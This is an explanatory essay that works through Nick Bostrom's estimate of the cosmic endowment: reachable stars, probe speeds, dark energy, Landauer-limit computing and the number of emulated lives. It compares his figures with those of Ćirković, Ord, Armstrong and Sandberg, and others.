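# How big is the cosmic endowment? Bostrom's estimate of humanity's reachable future

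## What is the cosmic endowment, and how did Bostrom first measure it?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization originating on Earth could ever reach and use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated its size in Box 7 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), titled "How big is the cosmic endowment?". He calculated that these resources could support at least 10^58 human lives, lived by minds running on computers. If a single teardrop of joy represented all the happiness in one such life, he wrote, the happiness of all these people "could fill and refill the Earth's oceans every second" for a hundred billion billion millennia.

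Other writers define the term slightly differently. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines it as the roughly 4 × 10^20 stars that probes from Earth could reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, defines it as what people could do with the available matter and energy, and so measures it in computer operations. The same endowment can therefore be expressed as a number of stars, computer operations or lives.

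Box 7 is in the book's sixth chapter, "Cognitive superpowers", which is about what an artificial intelligence could do if it far surpassed the rest of civilization at tasks such as strategy or technological research. Bostrom sketches how such a system might take power, then asks how much it could eventually command if nobody opposed it. His answer relies on the idea of a "wise singleton". A singleton is a political order with no outside opponents and enough internal coordination to act as one. It is wise if it is patient and alert to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom argues that above a certain level of capability, a wise singleton could go on to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. He thinks this level is low and that present-day human technology already exceeds it, but humanity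 lacks the unity and patience. Box 7 estimates the resources that could be reached. The calculation does not depend on who reaches them, and Bostrom had published a simpler version eleven years earlier, in a paper on what is lost when technology progresses slowly.

### The ideas behind the number

10^58 is a one followed by 58 zeros. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them, so 10^13 times 10^42 is 10^55. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude. For comparison, Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gives the number of people who have ever lived as about 100 billion, or 10^11. An input that is a thousand times too high adds only three to the exponent, so Bostrom can use very round numbers.

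Bostrom offers 10^58 as a lower bound on the number of lives that a civilization holding all those stars could support, using known physics and machines that engineers have at least outlined. A bound of this sort needs inputs that err on the low side, because a single extravagant one can make it too high. As Newberry points out, Bostrom's totals concern how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. That capacity would be just as large if humanity died out next century.

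The endowment is finite because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Distant galaxies recede from ours as the space between galaxies stretches, and the farther ones recede faster. Astronomers discovered the acceleration in the late 1990s and called whatever causes it dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy makes up about 70% of the energy density of the universe (Davis, 2025, *The Expanding Universe*).

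Why should acceleration put a limit on travel? In the far future the expansion becomes nearly exponential, so that distances between unbound galaxies double over and over in equal spans of time. A probe that flies at a steady speed covers the same number of light years in each span. Now plot its course on a map that grows along with the universe, so that galaxies keep roughly fixed positions (astronomers call distance on such a map comoving distance). Each leg of the journey is half as long on the map as the leg before. The legs add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, a sum that never gets past 2, however long the probe flies. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) expresses this as an integral:

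R = ∫ v / a(t) dt

Here R is the comoving distance covered, v is the probe's speed, and a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size today. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, R stays finite even over infinite time. If v is the speed of light, R is the radius of what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the affectable universe.

Many galaxies that telescopes can see are already beyond our reach. Davis calculates that galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8 are just now crossing the event horizon, the boundary beyond which light setting out today will never reach us. We see these galaxies by light they emitted billions of years ago, which has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength on the way here. The same limit applies in the other direction, so no signal that leaves Earth today will ever reach them.

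The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrated this with a parable in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). A civilization's cosmologists believe that they live in a universe whose expansion is not accelerating, so they expect to draw energy from an ever larger volume of space and survive indefinitely. Then new observations reveal a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy. They learn that their future energy supply is limited and that they have limited time to spread to other stars and galaxies.

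Bostrom relies on von Neumann probes to settle the region inside the edge. These are spacecraft that use material they find on arrival to build copies of themselves and other machines. A civilization would need only one successful launch. If every probe built one copy of itself and both carried on, 67 rounds of doubling would turn one probe into more than 10^20.

The settlers would surround each star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960. A Dyson sphere would collect far more energy than a planet receives, since the Sun's total output, on Newberry's figures, is about two billion times what falls on the Earth. The collectors would power computers running emulations, which are human minds reproduced by simulating their brains. Computing power is measured in operations, or elementary steps. Dividing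 the operations available each second by the number one brain needs each second gives the number of people who could be alive at once.

### The 2003 estimate

Bostrom first applied this method in "Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. Newberry treats the 2014 figures as an update of that paper's estimate. The paper is about what is lost through delay, since stars are pouring energy into empty space now and a civilization that arrives later cannot recover it. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way. He assumed 10^13 stars, 10^42 operations per second for each star, and 10^17 operations per second for each human brain.

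- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38 brains running at once

If a life lasts a century, 10^38 brains running at once amount to 10^38 lives per century. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so this is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29.

If colonization starts a hundred years late but otherwise runs as it would have, every settlement also starts a hundred years late, and a hundred years of each star's light goes unused. The 10^38 lives lost to the delay are the ones that this light could have powered.

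The computing power of a star is the most speculative of the three inputs. Bostrom took it from Robert Bradbury's design for a "Matrioshka brain", which Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), in *Matrioshka Brain*, describe as layers of Dyson spheres around a star that power a supercomputer. They calculate that such a structure would have 9 × 10^18 times the power of the fastest supercomputer of 2017, which peaked at about 125 million billion operations per second. If "power" here means computing speed, that is roughly 10^36 operations per second, a millionth of Bostrom's input. Chips from 2017 would reach about that speed if they ran on a star's worth of electricity. The remaining factor of a million would have to come from hardware that nobody has built, although Bostrom held that engineers had made a strong case for its feasibility.

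The estimate of the brain's operations per second is also rough, but this affects the result less. Arbital multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second to get 10^16, and calls the method "handwavy". Bostrom used 10^17 in 2003 and later 10^18 in Box 7. Across that range, the supercluster supports between 10^37 and 10^39 people at a time.

A reader may doubt that an emulation would have experiences at all. The estimate assumes that whatever matters morally about a brain depends on how it functions and could therefore survive a change of material. For anyone who rejects this, Bostrom gave a second version with ordinary bodies, supposing that 10^10 people could live around an average star:

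- 10^13 stars × 10^10 people = 10^23 people alive at once
- 10^23 ÷ (3.2 × 10^9) seconds in a century ≈ 3 × 10^13 lives per second

Without counting emulated minds, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space loses more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives. This is fifteen orders of magnitude lower than his estimate with emulations. He commented that the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

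The Virgo Supercluster is an odd unit for this purpose, because it is far smaller than the region that fast probes could reach and will not hold together. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) describes how accelerating expansion will turn each gravitationally bound system into an "island universe", with the Local Group, the Milky Way's immediate neighbourhood, entirely cut off from the rest of the supercluster in about 100 billion years. The supercluster still works as a lower bound, because the Virgo Cluster at its centre is only about fifty million light years away and settlers would have ample time to get there.

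### Why Bostrom set aside a larger figure

A much higher estimate was already available. In June 2002, *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (Walker, 2002) announced the first two papers of an online symposium in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an early version of "Astronomical Waste" and a paper by Ćirković. Ćirković also considered the local supercluster, and he estimated that a century's delay would lose about 10^46 lives.

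Ćirković derived his estimate from thermodynamics, without describing any machine. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an expanded version of the paper, sets out the steps. The stars of the supercluster emit at least 10^12 times as much light as the Sun, or about 10^48 joules over a century. Processing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which falls as the computer gets colder. Ćirković assumed that the computers would run at 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space. At that temperature, a century of starlight is enough to process 5 × 10^70 bits. He assumed that a civilization would turn a tenth of the energy into useful work, which leaves 5 × 10^69 bits. Dividing this by 10^23 bits, Dyson's figure for the complexity of one human being, gives 5 × 10^46 lives per century. Ćirković called this an absolute lower limit, since it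 left out other processes that degrade energy, as well as the risk that a civilization that stays small dies out before it can expand.

Bostrom objected that the estimate assumed all the lost entropy could have been put to productive use, when no known technology comes remotely close to that. Such an assumption would suit an upper bound but not a lower one. The expanded version allows for 10% efficiency, but a tenth of the theoretical maximum, in computers barely warmer than empty space, is far beyond any design Bostrom could cite. So he counted stars and multiplied by the output of a machine that someone had outlined.

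That objection explains only part of the gap. Ćirković's figure is 5 × 10^8 times Bostrom's. If one bit counts as one operation, Ćirković's supercluster has about 10^5 times as much computing available each second. The remaining factor of about 3,000 comes from how much computing each of them assumes a life requires. Bostrom assumes 10^17 operations per second for a century, or about 3 × 10^26 in total, while Ćirković assumes 10^23 bits for a whole life. But Dyson had derived the 10^23 from the heat that a human body gives off during one moment of awareness, which he took to last about a second. At that rate, a century of life requires 3 × 10^32 bits, and Ćirković's supply of bits is enough for fewer than 2 × 10^37 lives, which is below Bostrom's 10^38. Ćirković's figure therefore fails as a lower limit even if the machines are as efficient as he assumes.

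### A rate of loss and a total

Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10^38 is a rate, the number of potential lives lost for each century that colonization is delayed, while his 2014 figure of 10^58 is the total number of lives the whole endowment could support for as long as its stars shine. In Box 7 he assumed that a typical star keeps its brightness for 10^18 seconds, or about 300 million centuries. Over that time, the 2003 rate adds up to 3 × 10^46 lives for the Virgo Supercluster. (This is close to Ćirković's number only by coincidence, since his covered a single century.) The 2014 total is larger still because Bostrom counted more stars in Box 7 and assumed more efficient computers.

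The two numbers correspond to two kinds of loss. Astronomical waste is the value lost because the universe's resources go unused while colonization is delayed. Astronomical stakes are what would be lost if colonization never happened or went badly. Writers often conflate the two. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote of the "expected Astronomical Waste" if an asteroid wiped out humanity. In the stricter usage, that loss falls under astronomical stakes.

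The distinction matters because the waste is an immense number of lives but a tiny share of the total. A century's delay uses up one part in 300 million of a typical star's lifetime. The Forum entry gets a similar fraction from the age of the cosmos. The cosmos has lasted about ten billion years, so we shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in ten billion of its potential per year, or one in a hundred million per century. Extinction would forfeit all of that potential, so Bostrom concluded in 2003 that safety should come before speed.

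## How many stars could probes from Earth ever reach?

Bostrom's 2003 estimate stopped at the Virgo Supercluster. Box 7 covers everything a fast probe could reach, so its first input is a distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) expects cosmic distances to eventually double every 12 billion years. If they were already doubling at that rate, light leaving Earth today could reach a comoving distance of 12 ÷ ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. The actual limit is 16.5 billion light years, because the universe still grows by a larger fraction each year than it will in the far future. This is the radius of the affectable universe, which holds less than 5% of the observable galaxies.

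Probes that travel at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light could. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so at half the speed of light, probes could reach only one in eight of the galaxies that light could reach, and at a tenth of light speed, one in a thousand.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy within range. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life arises easily. Their method allows technology nobody has built, because it assumes that people can eventually copy anything that happens in nature and that machines can do any task people can. *Space races*, a follow-up paper, describes the scheme as an existence proof that had not been optimized for speed.

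The payload is a self-copying machine, or replicator, that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this figure by comparing the replicator to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the weight of a replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using very cautious assumptions.

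A Dyson swarm made from the planet Mercury powers the launch. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They use a tenth of the power to throw material into space and most of the rest to process it. Each batch takes five years to become working collectors in orbit, which beam power back to the mine and speed up the next batch. This feedback uses up the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The individual assumptions are loose, but growth is exponential, so a less efficient mine would need only a few more cycles.

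Electromagnetic guns then fire the probes straight at their targets. Flying directly takes no more energy than hopping from galaxy to galaxy, since a distant target only means a longer coast. Stopping is harder, because a rocket must carry the fuel it will burn later, so its mass grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose. To stop a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed, a fusion rocket needs a launch mass of about 14 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. Fission rockets are practical only up to about 50% of light speed, at 35 tons each. At 99%, the options are a 5-kilogram antimatter rocket or a probe with no main rocket.

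The "six hours" of the title come from the fusion version:

- One 15-ton probe at 80% of light speed carries 9 × 10^20 joules.
- Two probes for each of 7.62 × 10^8 galaxies need 1.37 × 10^30 joules.
- The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The swarm turns a third of this into usable power and the launchers waste half of that, which leaves 6.3 × 10^25 watts.
- 1.37 × 10^30 ÷ 6.3 × 10^25 ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

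The other versions take between 24 minutes and about two and a half hours. With the 500-ton replicator, the energy needed rises by a factor of 17 million, so the fusion launch takes 11,400 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours, and the fission launch takes 938 years. That is a far larger project, but it still takes a tiny fraction of the probes' travel time. After arrival, each replicator would build its own Dyson swarm and send probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star.

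Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Even if each probe folds down to a front of one square centimetre, only about one in 31 would survive the longest trip, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, the farthest galaxies would require more than 10^14 probes each. They warn that even leaving the Local Group would then become problematic, but by their own formula, 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough out to about 1.3 billion light years. That sphere contains a thousandth of the galaxies they hoped to reach.

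### Why coasting costs so much

These probes slow down because the expansion of space reduces the momentum of anything coasting through it. Each time cosmic distances double, the momentum halves. A probe launched at 50% of light speed has slowed to 28% by the time distances double. One launched at 99% starts with much more momentum, so it slows only to 96%. The first three columns below are Armstrong and Sandberg's results, with distances converted to light years, and the last column applies their cosmological figures to a probe that never slows down.

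| Launch speed | Reach when coasting (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach | Reach at constant speed (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 1.16 × 10^8 | 7.7 |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 7.62 × 10^8 | 12.4 |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.13 × 10^9 | 15.3 |

A probe that maintains 50% of light speed can travel almost twice as far as one that starts at that speed and coasts, so it can reach seven times as many galaxies. At 99% of light speed, the probe that maintains its speed can reach only about 50% more galaxies. A probe could maintain its speed with continuous thrust or, as Ord suggests, a civilization could break the journey into many shorter trips and accelerate again at each stop.

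A probe that has slowed down on the way needs less fuel to stop. The version without rockets relies on this slowing, which is enough only for the most remote targets. A probe launched at 99% of light speed will still be moving at about three-quarters of light speed some 30 billion years from now, when distances have grown sixfold and most of the galaxies in its range are already behind it. Anyone who relies on the 99% figure therefore needs antimatter or a way to brake against the target galaxy itself, such as a magnetic sail.

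### From galaxies to stars

In Box 7, Bostrom estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at 50% of light speed and 2 × 10^20 at 99%. Dividing these by Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts gives 5.2 × 10^10 and 4.8 × 10^10 stars per galaxy. Bostrom almost certainly used their counts and assumed 50 billion stars per galaxy, as they worked at his institute in Oxford and thank him in their paper. That assumption is low by their own figures, which are 250 billion stars for the Milky Way and an average of nearly 300 billion per bright galaxy in the observable universe.

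Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, almost five times Armstrong and Sandberg's highest total. His sphere has nearly twice the volume because its limit is how far light can travel, rather than how far a coasting probe can. The rest of the difference arises because Armstrong and Sandberg included only bright galaxies, while Ord used a newer survey estimate that includes many small, faint ones. As he points out, adding these makes the average galaxy smaller, so a large increase in galaxies can mean a small increase in stars.

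Stars are what matter for Box 7, and here Ord gives a wide range, from 10^21 to 10^23. The top of it is hard to believe. It is twice the number that Armstrong and Sandberg give for the whole observable universe, which has 22 times the volume. It also conflicts with Ord's own account of where the mass is:

- The affectable universe contains around 10^53 kilograms of mass and energy, of which 31%, or 3 × 10^52 kilograms, is matter.
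- Dark matter and thin gas between the galaxies make up 98% of this matter, which leaves 6 × 10^50 kilograms for stars and everything else.
- An average star has half the mass of the Sun, or 10^30 kilograms, so there is room for at most 6 × 10^20 stars.

Rounding in the first line could raise the answer to about 10^21, but not to 10^23. Probes coasting from 99% of light speed could reach roughly half the volume of the affectable universe, and so perhaps 3 × 10^20 stars. Box 7's 2 × 10^20 and Arbital's 4 × 10^20 are both close to that. The star count is accurate enough for a calculation that rounds to the nearest power of ten, provided that probes can reach such speeds. If they reach only 50% of light speed and have to coast, the endowment shrinks by a factor of about 30.

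A count of today's stars is only a rough guide to what settlers would find. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the galaxies takes 30 billion years, and reaching 90% takes 60 billion. The typical star in Box 7 shines for about 32 billion years, so many of today's stars will have burned out before anyone arrives. But new stars will still be forming, and the smallest red dwarfs last for trillions of years.

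### What a late start loses

Every year, the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year and some three galaxies slip out of reach for good. That amounts to thousands of stars every second. As a share of the whole it is about one part in 5 billion a year, and Ord's figures for longer delays show how much would be left:

| Delay | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within range |
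|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the Local Group's 55 galaxies |

The percentages are nearly the same for any constant speed above 2% of the speed of light. Over a century, one part in 50 million is lost as galaxies drift out of reach. That is about six times the loss from wasted starlight that Bostrom counted in 2003, which was one part in 300 million, but both are minute. Ord concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the probes, or the chance of surviving to launch them, by one part in 5 billion.

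### Other civilizations

Box 7 assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilizations. Even if that is true, humanity might not get the whole endowment. Ord shows that a civilization beyond the edge of what we can now observe could, if it started early enough, reach some of the same places as our descendants. To rule out any contact, we would have to be alone within 79.4 billion light years, a region with five times the volume of the observable universe.

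Rival civilizations might take some of the stars that probes from Earth could otherwise reach. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" aliens, which expand fast, visibly change the regions they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The model starts from the observation that humanity seems strangely early. If intelligent life requires several unlikely evolutionary steps, most of it should appear far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars. Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early, because no new civilizations could arise once they had filled the universe.

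Hanson and colleagues fit the model to Earth's history and the lack of visible aliens. They estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. If humanity became one of them and got a typical share, it would have between 1/40,000 and 1/140 of the 4.13 × 10^9 galaxies behind Box 7's higher star count. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives would then fall to between 10^53 and 10^56.

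The model depends heavily on the claim that we are early. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle goes away if evolution needed fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Nobody knows whether planets around red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, can support advanced life.

Our failure to see any sign of these aliens is weaker evidence against them than it appears. Ord explains that a civilization spreading at half the speed of light is already halfway here when its first light reaches us, and a faster one gives even less warning. It could also stay hidden by delaying any activity that would be visible from afar. The physicist S. Jay Olson has proposed searching galaxy surveys for regions that such a civilization has altered. These regions would look egg-shaped, with the narrow end pointing towards us, and we could tell from their shape how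 fast the frontier is moving.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached us from 388 million galaxies. Apparently none took over the Earth, which suggests that expanding civilizations are rarer than one in several hundred million galaxies. But if one had arrived early enough, humans would probably not be here to notice, so we could observe only an Earth that nobody had taken, however common such civilizations are elsewhere. So Box 7's assumption could easily be wrong, though on the grabby model the error would be two to five orders of magnitude out of 58.

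### If dark energy is fading

All of these distances depend on dark energy being constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy with w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. The main challenge to this assumption comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that maps millions of galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. When cosmologists combine DESI's data with other observations, the best fit has w below −1 in the past and above −1 today, which would mean that dark energy is now weakening.

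Physicists express the strength of such evidence in sigmas. At 3 sigma, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about once in 370 tries, and a discovery conventionally needs 5 sigma. The survey's second batch of results, from 2025, favoured changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma when combined with cosmic microwave background data, according to a table in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026). Adding supernovae gave 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue, and recalibrating the supernovae narrowed the range to between 3.2 and 3.3. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues' *DESI DR2 Results IV* (August 2026) added new measurements of distant gas clouds and found 2.7 sigma without supernovae and 3.2 with them.

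The signal has persisted in further data but has not grown stronger. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) calls the case fragile because it changes with the choice of supernovae and statistical method. However, *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that none of the many attempts it reviews has traced the signal to a single faulty data set. Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a separate catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points to changing dark energy.

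Mild weakening of dark energy would enlarge the endowment. Ord notes that as long as w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Redoing his integral with w fixed at −0.9 and everything else unchanged moves the edge of the reachable region from 16.5 to about 19.4 billion light years and increases its volume by about 60%. At −0.8 the volume triples. Neither change would increase the estimate of 10^58 tenfold.

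If w rose above −1/3 for good, the expansion of the universe would stop accelerating and there would be no limit on how far probes could travel. The formula that cosmologists fit to the DESI data does give such a rise if they extend it far into the future, but the data constrain only the past. Even with unlimited reach, resources might still be limited. Ord expects that most matter would have decayed before probes arrived at the remotest places, and that in a large enough universe other civilizations would eventually surround us.

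Dark energy could also change so much that the universe stops expanding and collapses, which Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a "remote possibility". A collapse need not reduce the number of galaxies within reach, because probes cover more comoving distance per light year of flight as space contracts. Settlers would mainly have less time to use the stars they reached. If the universe ended 20 billion years from now, even the nearest stars would shine for less than two-thirds of the period assumed in Box 7, and probes sent to the farther galaxies would arrive with little time left.

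## How does Box 7 get from stars to 10^58 lives?

Bostrom gives one total for people with bodies and another for emulations. Both start from the 2 × 10^20 stars within range of probes launched at 99% of light speed. According to a note in the book, he derived this count from the average density of matter in the universe, not from a count of galaxies, although the figure fits an average of 50 billion stars per galaxy.

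### People with bodies

Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, that each such planet is home to a billion people for a billion years, and that each person lives for a century.

- 2 × 10^20 stars × 10% = 2 × 10^19 planets
- 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^16 lives per planet
- 2 × 10^19 planets × 10^16 lives = 2 × 10^35 lives

He rounds this to 10^35. The 10% is a rough guess. Bostrom cites a prediction that a third of stars broadly like the Sun have a rocky planet at a suitable distance. About 23% of nearby stars are of this kind, so 7.6% of all stars would have such a planet, and red dwarfs may add more. The assumed population is low. Newberry points out that a billion is less than almost any published estimate of how many people the Earth can support.

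Settlers need not live on planets. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building hollow cylinders in space, with people living on the inside and rotation replacing gravity. Bostrom raises the total to perhaps 10^43 lives by assuming settlers build these. He doesn't show his working, but the figure comes to 5 × 10^22 lives per star. Newberry estimates from the Sun's output that the Solar System alone could support about 10^27 lives. By that standard, 10^43 is too low by a factor of about 20,000.

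### Emulations

The larger total depends on how much computing a star can power.

- A Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun collects about 10^26 watts.
- At room temperature, that is enough for about 10^47 operations per second.
- 10^47 operations per second × 2 × 10^20 stars ≈ 10^67 operations per second
- A typical star shines for 10^18 seconds, so the endowment allows about 10^85 operations.
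- An emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 for a century of experience.
- 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58 lives

Bostrom rounds at several steps, but the errors nearly cancel. Keeping the 2 in the star count and the 3.2 × 10^9 seconds in a century gives 6 × 10^57 lives. If probes reach only 50% of light speed, the total falls to 2 × 10^56. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) still gives 10^35 lives for people with bodies and 10^58 or more for digital minds.

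For comparison, Bostrom estimates that simulating every nerve cell in the history of life on Earth would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations. The endowment is enough for at least 10^41 such simulations.

The Sun is a reasonable guide to a typical star's lifetime output, because most stars are smaller and dimmer but last longer. Bostrom's typical star emits 10^44 joules over its lifetime. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* uses a formula in which lifetime output is proportional to mass, and for an average star of 0.7 solar masses it gives 8 × 10^43 joules. This is close to Bostrom's figure, though some of that light will have escaped before settlers arrive.

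At these rates, each star would power 10^29 emulations at once, and energy would run out long before material for their memory did. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts a brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates that planets and other solid bodies within range of the fastest probes have a total mass of 2.7 × 10^47 kilograms, or 1.3 × 10^27 kilograms per star. That leaves 13 grams for each emulation, or about 80 million carbon atoms for every bit it has to store.

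### Why the total rose a millionfold in a year

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a much smaller estimate of 10^54 years of emulated life, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. The paper's notes list the inputs. The paper does not state a star count, but one can be calculated from the distance and density it uses.

| Input | 2013 paper | Box 7 | Effect on the total |
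|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | 7 times higher |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 | 100,000 times higher |
| Time a star shines | 5 billion years | 32 billion years | 6 times higher |
| Operations per second per emulation | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10 times lower |

Together, these changes multiply the total by about 400,000, which rounding turns into a million. Nearly all of the increase comes from a higher estimate of computing power. In 2013 Bostrom still used the same estimate for Bradbury's Matrioshka brain as in 2003, but in Box 7 he replaced it with a figure from the physics of computation.

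The 2013 paper also gives the total as "10^71 basic computational operations", which is too low. A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^54 years at 10^17 operations per second come to about 3 × 10^78 operations. The printed figure is exactly 10^54 × 10^17, so Bostrom seems to have forgotten to convert years into seconds. The error doesn't affect the number of lives.

### How cheap is an operation?

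The figure of 10^47 comes from the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At 300 degrees, roughly room temperature, erasing a bit costs at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Dividing 10^26 watts by this gives 3.5 × 10^46 erasures per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^47. (The Sun's actual output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts would give 1.3 × 10^47.)

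Box 7 therefore assumes that computers run at the theoretical limit of energy efficiency, an assumption Bostrom had objected to in Ćirković's estimate. In 2014 he defended it by arguing that engineers have outlined mechanical computers with molecule-sized parts that could come close to the limit. He may be right, but assuming such efficiency is hard to reconcile with his claim to be making "quite conservative assumptions". Each emulation would run on a thousandth of a watt, while a living brain uses about 20 watts.

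A second problem is that Bostrom measures the supply of computation in bit erasures, while researchers usually state the brain's needs in floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers with many digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits. Long multiplication of two such numbers takes 576 one-digit products and about as many one-digit additions, and in ordinary circuits most of these steps discard information. One floating-point operation therefore requires roughly a thousand erasures. If Bostrom's 10^18 operations are of this kind, the total falls to about 10^55 lives. Less precise arithmetic would reduce the number of erasures. So would circuits that avoid erasing bits, but Bostrom treats those as a possible bonus on top of 10^58, so he can't also rely on them to reach it.

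### How much computing does a mind need?

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 floating-point operations per second for a human brain and reports that published estimates run from 10^15 to 10^17. It treats this figure as a unit of comparison and does not claim that a computer that fast would reproduce a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15, the preferred estimate in a 2020 survey by the researcher Joe Carlsmith.

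These estimates vary because brains don't do arithmetic, so any figure depends on how one translates brain activity into computer operations. One could count a single operation each time a neuron or a connection might fire. But the exact timing of signals and the chemicals around a cell can also matter, and a model that included them would need far more computing. Carlsmith was also asking only what it would take to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way, and reproducing a particular person could require much more detail.

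The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. It cites a range from 10^15 to 10^30, from a 2008 study that Bostrom wrote with Sandberg. The table shows how the total changes across these estimates if everything else in Box 7 stays the same.

| Operations per second | Source | Lives at one erasure per operation | Lives at 1,000 erasures per operation |
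|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 6 × 10^60 | 6 × 10^57 |
| 10^16 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 6 × 10^59 | 6 × 10^56 |
| 10^18 | Box 7 | 6 × 10^57 | 6 × 10^54 |
| 10^30 | Top of the range in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* | 6 × 10^45 | 6 × 10^42 |

If Carlsmith's figure is right, Bostrom's total still holds despite the problem with erasures, because 10^15 operations at a thousand erasures each come to 10^18 erasures. At the other extreme, an emulation would use at least a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, and keeping people in bodies would take less energy.

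If emulations turn out not to be conscious, none of these totals measures lives in the sense that matters to Bostrom. The endowment could then support his 10^43 lives in space habitats, or 10^35 if people stay on planets. Applying Newberry's figure for the Solar System to every star in range would raise that capacity to about 10^47. Only the most demanding estimates of what an emulation needs to run would reduce the estimate by at least as much.

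### Why Bostrom calls it a lower bound

Bostrom thinks the true capacity is probably much larger than 10^58 lives, because he left out three ways of getting more computing from the same region.

The first is reversible computing. The Landauer limit applies only when a computer discards information. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory, so in principle it uses energy only to load inputs and record outputs. It still has to erase some information to correct errors. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, add that a conscious being with a finite memory must keep making observations and forgetting old ones, both of which use energy. They conclude that no civilization can think forever on a finite supply of energy.

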